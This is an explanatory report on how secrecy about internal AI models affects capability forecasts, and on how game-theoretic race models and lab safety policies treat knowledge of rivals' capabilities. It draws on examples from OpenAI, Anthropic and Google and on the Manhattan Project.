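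Secrecy harms forecasts of inputs, such as training compute, more because they rely on numbers that companies now withhold. In its May 2026 table of models, Epoch AI gives training compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outside estimates of a closed model's compute can easily be wrong by a year's growth in training compute.

Better figures would only partly solve the problem, because some developers use compute far more efficiently than others. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used almost eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4.

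Still, forecasters who track inputs can anticipate a change before any score shows it, for example when a company is about to train a model with far more compute than usual.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results

OpenAI had the inputs it needed to forecast its own model's performance. Shortly after it began training GPT-4, it predicted the final loss very accurately by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

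OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and used this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the left-hand side from 4 to 2, which raises the typical pass rate from about 2% to 14%. Another hundredfold increase should halve the left-hand side again, to 1, and raise the pass rate to about 37%. A developer can therefore use models that fail almost every time to predict a large improvement.

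OpenAI recorded these predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning test on which larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, so extending that trend would have given the wrong prediction. OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, so its full record may be less impressive.

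Outsiders could have afforded the small training runs that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss. Based on Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of these runs used less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. But a curve fitted to small runs works only for models that a developer builds in the same way, and outsiders knew neither OpenAI's method nor how much compute GPT-4 would use.

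### Forecasting without the inputs

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to predict some results without knowing a model's compute. The paper analyzes the scores of 77 open models on eight common benchmarks and finds that three underlying abilities explain about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, explains nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

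They then used two formulas, simplified here to a single ability, S:

S = θ × log C + ν

Y = h / (1 + e^−(βS + a))

Y is the model's score on some harder task, h is the highest score the formula allows (usually 100%), and the other letters are fitted constants. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently, but the second formula is the same for every family. Outsiders can't use the first formula for a closed model whose compute is secret, but anyone with access to the model can measure S with ordinary benchmarks and use the second.

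Ruan and colleagues tested forecasts on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take many actions in a row. They set aside the best tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from the results of much weaker models. For other tasks, they published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Those predictions also held up well.

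The second formula also helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. If βS rises by 1, a score of 10% rises to about 23%, while a score of 50% rises to 73%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the first few low scores will underestimate later ones.

To predict GPT-4's score on agent tasks with this method, a forecaster needs GPT-4's scores on the ordinary tests. An outsider can therefore use it to learn more about a model that is already available, but not to predict how good next year's model will be.

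Forecasters can use the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, a year and a half after it stopped publishing its methods. Secrecy has therefore not made the trend in scores erratic.

Secrecy may have hidden the change that started this trend, though. Models that do not reason at length have gained only 6 points a year. A forecast that the best models would improve at that rate from September 2024 would have been 16 points too low two years later. OpenAI already had good reason to expect faster progress, because it had been developing its reasoning method in secret for most of a year.

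### How long models stay internal

Forecasters who rely on public scores also have to allow for models they cannot see. In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck puts the delay before GPT-4's release at about seven months and OpenAI's secrecy about o1 at ten months. The o1 figure is based on an early form of the project, known as Q*, which existed by November 2023. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. This implies a gap of two to nine months between training and release, depending on which of the model's two versions he meant.

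Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It published the model's test results six weeks later but gave access only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. At the start of August, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September.

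| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training ended, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project existed, November 2023 | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2–9 months |
| o3 | Announced with scores, December 2024 | April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | To selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
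| GPT-6 Astra | Internal version, by 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First results, September 2026 | Not released by 7 October 2026 | At least several weeks |

The intervals start at different stages of development, so they do not show whether companies now wait longer. Laboratories also held models back when they still published their methods. DeepMind published its Gopher paper a year after it finished training the model.

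A company can also disclose what a model can do long before releasing it. OpenAI published test scores for o3 four months before customers could use it, and it has often revealed internal models by announcing their results in mathematics. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran one on ten research problems in February. In September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month, it said an internal model had settled more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

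Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (7 October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 722 papers by the model but still had not released it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, very roughly one group for every eleven problems. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, Willison pointed out that it did not say how many attempts had failed. Forecasters could therefore judge the later model's mathematical ability better, even though they couldn't use it. They could learn much less from the papers about how good it was at other work.

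### What a hidden lead does to a forecast

Suppose the best models improve by 15 ECI points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and the best internal model is four months ahead of the best public one:

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

An outsider who assumes the best public model is the best in existence will therefore underestimate the top score by 5 points. That is roughly the difference in score between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. It is also within the uncertainty of a single model's score.

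A hidden lead that stays at four months does not affect the slope of the public trend. A forecaster can still predict next year's public models correctly and will be wrong only about companies' unreleased models. Changes in the lead do distort the trend. If the lead grows from two months to six over a year, the public models will show only eight months of progress, or 10 points instead of 15. Forecasters would see a slowdown that had not happened, and the next release could surprise them.

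Observers disagree about whether such leads are growing. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argued that companies increasingly had systems far ahead of what the public could use. It cited an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in a top mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Buck thinks competition has mostly pushed companies to release models sooner. He expects this to reverse if one company gets far enough ahead to feel safe waiting, perhaps because its own models are speeding up its research.

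### How accurate forecasts have been

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from Hypermind, a company that pays people to make predictions. They covered the best scores any model would reach by June 2022 on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Around the end of 2024, 421 people made similar forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives that survey's results.

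| Benchmark | Forecast for | Best score when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 7% | 13% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | End of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
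| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The largest error was on MATH in 2022, even though the laboratories were still publishing their methods. Hypermind's forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, a reader notes that the forecasters probably had only two earlier results to work from, one from GPT-2 and one from GPT-3. Neither model had written out its reasoning or chosen the most common of several answers. Google reached 50.3% using both techniques, which researchers published only after the forecasts were made in 2021.

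MMLU is different because a model that would beat the forecast already existed. DeepMind had finished training Gopher, which scored 60%, in December 2020, eight months before the forecasts. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, reached 68%. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were.

*AI forecasting two years in* reports that Hypermind's new forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, and that the following year's best MMLU score was again far outside the predicted range. That score was GPT-4's 86.4%, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about a week before the forecasts closed. Undisclosed models therefore contributed to forecasting errors even before OpenAI stopped publishing its methods.

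Forecasts for 2025 were much closer, but secrecy may still do harm. By then, forecasters had many more results to extrapolate from. Some had also seen o3's scores while the model was still internal. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of progress. A group with more typical views might have done worse.

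Some forecasters went wrong because they expected companies to be more secretive than they were. Epoch AI thinks they guessed 20 points too low on Cybench partly because they expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores, which might draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. It suspects the same mistake played a small part when they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which OpenAI did.

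The survey's forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. Even if they had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth rather than from missing information.

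Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made new forecasts in mid-January 2026. By early March, her forecast for the length of software task that models could complete that year already looked clearly too low, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new leading models on 5 February. The companies were probably already testing these models when she made her forecast, so some of their employees could have made a better one.

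### How much better insiders can forecast

Buck guesses that he would learn about as much from working at a frontier laboratory as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. The laboratory employees he asked gave similar answers. He already talks to many laboratory employees, so a forecaster with fewer contacts would probably gain more. His estimate covers any information useful for making AI safe, not just information about capabilities. If it applied to capabilities alone, 2.5 months would correspond to about 3 ECI points.

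Employees usually know only their own company's secrets. Buck has heard that OpenAI's researchers wrongly assumed other labs already knew how to train models to reason by reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek-V3 was better than most employees of American labs expected. But Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew DeepMind's improved scaling law before DeepMind published it, which would have helped them forecast from inputs.

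Some forecasters worry more about access to models than about published methods. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that wide public use is valuable for finding out what a model can do. It believes releasing a model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, loses most of the benefits of a public release.

Even evaluators with special access sometimes have to rely partly on the long-term trend to judge a model's capabilities, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a judgement assumes that the trend will continue, it cannot be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

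Nobody appears to have published a comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts on the same questions. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to record predictions of various capabilities before training large models, and hoped that others would too. If companies published those predictions after each release, outsiders could compare them with their own and see how much the missing information had reduced the accuracy of outside forecasts.

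## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make a race safer or more dangerous?

If laboratories disclosed more about their unreleased AI models, they would help forecasters but also rivals. Whether rivals would then take more risks or fewer depends on how much they mind losing, how likely a small lead is to decide the race, and whether they can still react to what they learn. In the simplest formal model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In models that allow for luck or repeated moves, openness about capabilities is often safer. These formal models are all very simplified, and nobody appears to have measured their key quantities for real AI companies.

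### A race between teams of different ability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

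A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team could overtake a fully cautious leader by dropping all its precautions, but if µ is 10, it usually could not.

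The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so the higher chance of winning adds es × d/µ. But the team also adds a risk of d to the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

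If each team knows only its own capability, x, more capable teams can be safer. The same kind of balancing gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s is a team's safety and s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1). The most capable team wins, and with n teams its capability is nµ/(n + 1) on average.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, ∆, matters. When the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − ∆. It would then get at most s − ∆, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The two amounts are equal when s = ∆/e, so the leader can be this safe without tempting the second team to overtake. The gap averages µ/(n + 1).

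The table gives the resulting risk of disaster. Safety can't exceed 1, so the formulas change once µ is large enough for some winners to be completely safe.

| Teams know | Winner's safety | Risk for small µ | Risk for large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, if µ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x/k | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)k] | kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ], if µ ≥ k |
| Everyone's | ∆/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ], if µ ≥ e |

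With two teams, these formulas can rank private and public knowledge either way:

| Two teams | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the more teams know, the more likely a disaster becomes. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm caused by true information becoming known. In the second row, teams are still safest when they know nothing, but knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only their own.

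### Why the gap between the top two matters

Suppose e is 1, µ is 2, and the leader has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 whatever its rival's capability. If it knows its rival has 1.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.3, because a more cautious leader could lose. If it knows its rival has only 0.3, it takes full precautions. Public knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and one-sided races safer. For these values of e and µ, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in one-sided races on average.

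Lower enmity helps more when capabilities are public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 then doubles the safety that a leader with a given small lead can maintain, since s = ∆/e. If teams know only their own capabilities, k falls from 2 to 1.5, so safety rises by only a third. The leader still has to allow for the possibility that its rival is close behind.

With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until µ reaches about 1.7. When µ is much larger, private knowledge is safer. For example, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with public knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but it then wins only if all the others are weak too. With public knowledge, even two very strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close.

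Adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public, but not always when they are private. With private capabilities, e at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five doubles the risk, from 1/3 to 2/3. With µ at 10, the same change reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### Adding luck

In this model, a team with even a slightly higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The chance of winning depends on the lead in score, after subtracting safety:

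P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

Luck makes the biggest difference to evenly matched rivals. In the older model, they drop all precautions if both know they are equal. In the model with luck, a state that lowers its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by only md/4, where m is larger when luck matters less. Each state balances this gain against the added risk by choosing a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity, or full safety if this is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals take full precautions if m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.22 if m is 10.

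Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two opposing effects of learning a rival's capability. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but may drastically cut safety when they discover that they are close. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, close rivals have less reason to cut safety, because doing so no longer guarantees a win. Luck reduces the risk less when capabilities are private, because states that know they are weak still cut safety and win more often by chance.

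As a result, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In an example with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. But the added risk is limited even then. As m becomes very large, the older model's formulas apply, and they give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

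They also let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, instead of assuming that only the winner's matter, because a losing state may still run dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, since each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would still take full precautions.

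Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. They therefore favour revealing capabilities early and are more cautious about revealing them later. It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is now. Scaling laws make the benefits of more compute fairly predictable, which suggests a decisive race. But the leader on Epoch AI's index changes every few weeks, so a small lead at one moment seems to decide very little.

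Emery-Xu, Park and Trager chose their historical examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples are suggestive but cannot test the model. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, for example, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and sped up its own satellite project, as the model predicts for close rivals with public capabilities. But prestige could also explain the American reaction. In a plain-language summary, they warn readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

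### Publishing methods and revealing capabilities

A laboratory that publishes a method also helps its rivals build better systems. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats this separately from openness about capabilities. If developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so their capabilities are closer together and more of them are near the front.

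A narrow lead leaves less time for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a system that needs six more months of work on controls after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a lead of a few weeks would have to give up first place to do that work. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. A developer far ahead can accept this for a while, but one in a close race may not be able to.

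Bostrom considers the effect of openness about capabilities more mixed. Such openness could help governments and the public prepare, and better forecasts of the dangers could bring more money for safety research. But he also cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that it could intensify the race.

The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu cover only this second kind of openness, because they change what teams know without changing the teams' capabilities. When a real laboratory stops publishing, its rivals usually lose both a method they could have copied and some of the evidence of how strong it is. Each laboratory still knows its own strength, so a race between closed laboratories resembles the case of private knowledge.

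The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues can give a rough idea of the combined effect. Only differences in capability affect who wins, so µ can stand for how far apart the teams might be. Publishing methods should make µ smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that two teams stop publishing and µ doubles as a result.

| | e = 1, µ rises from 1 to 2 | e = 0.5, µ rises from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open: small differences, public capabilities | 2/3 | 2/3 |
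| Larger differences, still public | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Closed: larger differences, private capabilities | 1/3 | 5/9 |

Most of the benefit of secrecy here comes from keeping the teams further apart. Hiding capabilities adds a little to that benefit when enmity is high, but cancels more than half of it when enmity is 0.5. In the latter case, secrecy makes the race safer only if it raises µ from 0.5 to above 0.75. Secrecy about methods may not raise µ that much if it slows AI rivals only slightly.

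The safest policy in this second example is to hide methods but reveal capabilities. Laboratories already do something like this for the models they sell, but much less for internal models, so rivals' knowledge falls between the public and private cases. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could have such partial knowledge but do not analyze that case.

Openness could also reduce enmity. Bostrom argues that if developers expect to share in the benefits even when a rival wins, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. Lower enmity never increases the risk in either model. But Bostrom points out that a laboratory that can stop publishing at any time has not really committed to sharing.

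### What if there is no single winner?

The older model's result depends on a sudden jump in reward, since a team that gets just ahead of its rival gains the whole prize. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, removes this jump and derives a simple rule. A developer should move resources from safety to capabilities only if:

(percentage fall in its chance of being safe) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < share of the value it loses if its rival wins

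Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its system would be safe. Cutting corners would lower the chance of safety to 79%, a relative fall of 1.25%. If it would also raise the chance of winning to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, the fall is 1.25 times the gain, and the company should not cut corners even if its rival's success would be worth nothing to it. If it would raise the chance of winning to 53%, a relative gain of 6%, the fall is about 0.21 times the gain, and cutting corners is worthwhile if the rival's success would be worth over 21% less to the company than its own.

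According to the post, uncertainty about rivals has a similar effect to luck, because a developer cannot be sure that a small cut in safety will put it ahead. This helps explain why ignorance looks so safe in the older model, where nothing else makes the result of such a cut uncertain. In the AI market, luck already makes the result somewhat uncertain, and a company that comes second can still earn a lot of money, so information about rivals is probably less dangerous than the older model suggests.

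One reader of the post objected that most of the pressure comes from the many small rewards for slightly better AI, which companies need in order to pay for the next round of research. Removing the single large prize would not remove this pressure.

### What if companies can respond to one another?

Teams in the older model choose once and cannot react to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed continuously, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

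If two equal companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Both companies do better by keeping pace if the risk of disaster from racing, as a constant yearly rate, is higher than this. For example, if safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), α is 30% a year and β is 10% a year, both should prefer to keep pace when the risk is above 10% a year.

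The companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, both outcomes are possible, and a company will race if it expects its rival to. Knowledge of rivals helps in this middle range, since each company can hold back on condition that the other does too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's next version, a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed delay. Suppose the delay is four months and g is one half. A company that secretly switches to full speed will be ahead by two months' worth of full-speed work before its rival sees anything. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. This is a strong argument for transparency about internal models, and it holds even if the companies remain just as hostile to each other. But this version assumes that a hidden system endangers nobody until its developer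 deploys it, which may be too optimistic, and that the companies cannot spend money to speed up safety progress.

A close race may also be safer than the older model suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which the players' knowledge can grow over time. In this model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This makes sense if a hostile rival that has fallen behind would rather gamble than accept defeat, in which case public knowledge of a large gap would not make it more cautious.

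Some recent work still uses the older simplifications. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, in a race that ends when one of them builds it. It leaves each country's uncertainty about who is ahead to later research.

### What people do when they can see a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. Each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Winners who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

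The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other).

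The experiment somewhat supports the idea that knowing a rival is ahead can encourage recklessness. It cannot show whether secrecy would be safer, because no group of players had to guess their opponent's position. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, with AI language models as the players. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so they may be poor substitutes for human decision-makers.

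### Bluffing and spying

Most of these models fix in advance what information each side has and assume that it is accurate. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a case in which it was false. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, apparently hoping that the United States would see no point in competing. Instead, the United States believed it was behind and built missiles faster. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. A laboratory that exaggerates the capabilities of its unreleased AI systems could provoke its rivals in the same way, so disclosures are more likely to calm a race if outsiders can check them.

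Rivals can also steal information that a group keeps secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its role-playing games about the future of AI. A rival that steals the weights learns how strong the model is and can also run it, which narrows the leader's advantage. If the leader does not discover the theft, it will go on believing it has time for precautions.

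## How do laboratories and governments act on what they believe about rivals?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's written safety policies both depend partly on what their competitors are doing. Anthropic promises to delay a very powerful model if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close to building one. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous system with weaker ones. Both companies therefore need facts that their rivals mostly keep secret. Since September 2026, companies and governments have started to show evaluators and regulators more of these facts without publishing methods.

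### Competitors in the safety policies

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

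The new commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to follow, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

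Anthropic therefore needs clear evidence to start a delay but can end one simply because its beliefs have changed. It gives no figure for what counts as a significant lead. Clear evidence will be hard to get because the lead changes so often and some of the strongest models are kept in-house. OpenAI's secrecy about its internal models therefore makes Anthropic less likely to have to delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

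Anthropic must also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risks and Anthropic can't yet match them. To apply this clause, Anthropic would need to know about its rivals' safety measures as well as their capabilities. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but this is not a promise.

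OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

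| Clause | What the company must know | Who decides | If it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays when ahead | No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic matches careful rivals | Every competitor with such a model has contained the risks | The same | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI relaxes its safeguards | A rival has a dangerous system with weaker safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group | Safeguards stay in place |

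When they don't know what rivals can do, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards, but Anthropic is released from its duty to delay. In both companies, the people who judge the evidence have a commercial interest in the answer, though there are some checks on their decisions. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. If Anthropic argues that it should go ahead because other developers' models pose much of the same danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

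### Code reds at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to work on new AI products. In January, the newspaper reported that Google planned more than 20 products and a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March.

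Safety work may have suffered too. That April, Bloomberg reported that a manager responsible for AI governance had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed the risks on to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. The "code red" is better evidence of the mood at Google than of any particular decision, and the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not issued one. Google had had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021, so ChatGPT probably taught its managers more about demand for chatbots than about what was technically possible.

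Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red in a memo to staff on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Information*, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health features in order to improve ChatGPT. Its priorities clearly changed, but the effect on release dates is less certain. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and the *Journal* reported that executives had refused some employees' request for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on the model for months and that the code red was not why it appeared that week.

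None of these reports establishes that OpenAI cut safety tests because of Gemini 3. There is some evidence that competition had shortened testing earlier. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

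### The German bomb that Germany was not building

Google and OpenAI were reacting to products that anyone could try, but the Allies in the Second World War had much less information about their rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Many physicists in Britain and America assumed that Germany had a head start on an atomic bomb.

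Germany had a nuclear programme, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German scientists continued small-scale research on reactors. That year, the United States began its full-scale project, which cost about $2 billion by the end of the war. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project at about that time because the German threat had gone, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its bomb in July 1945.

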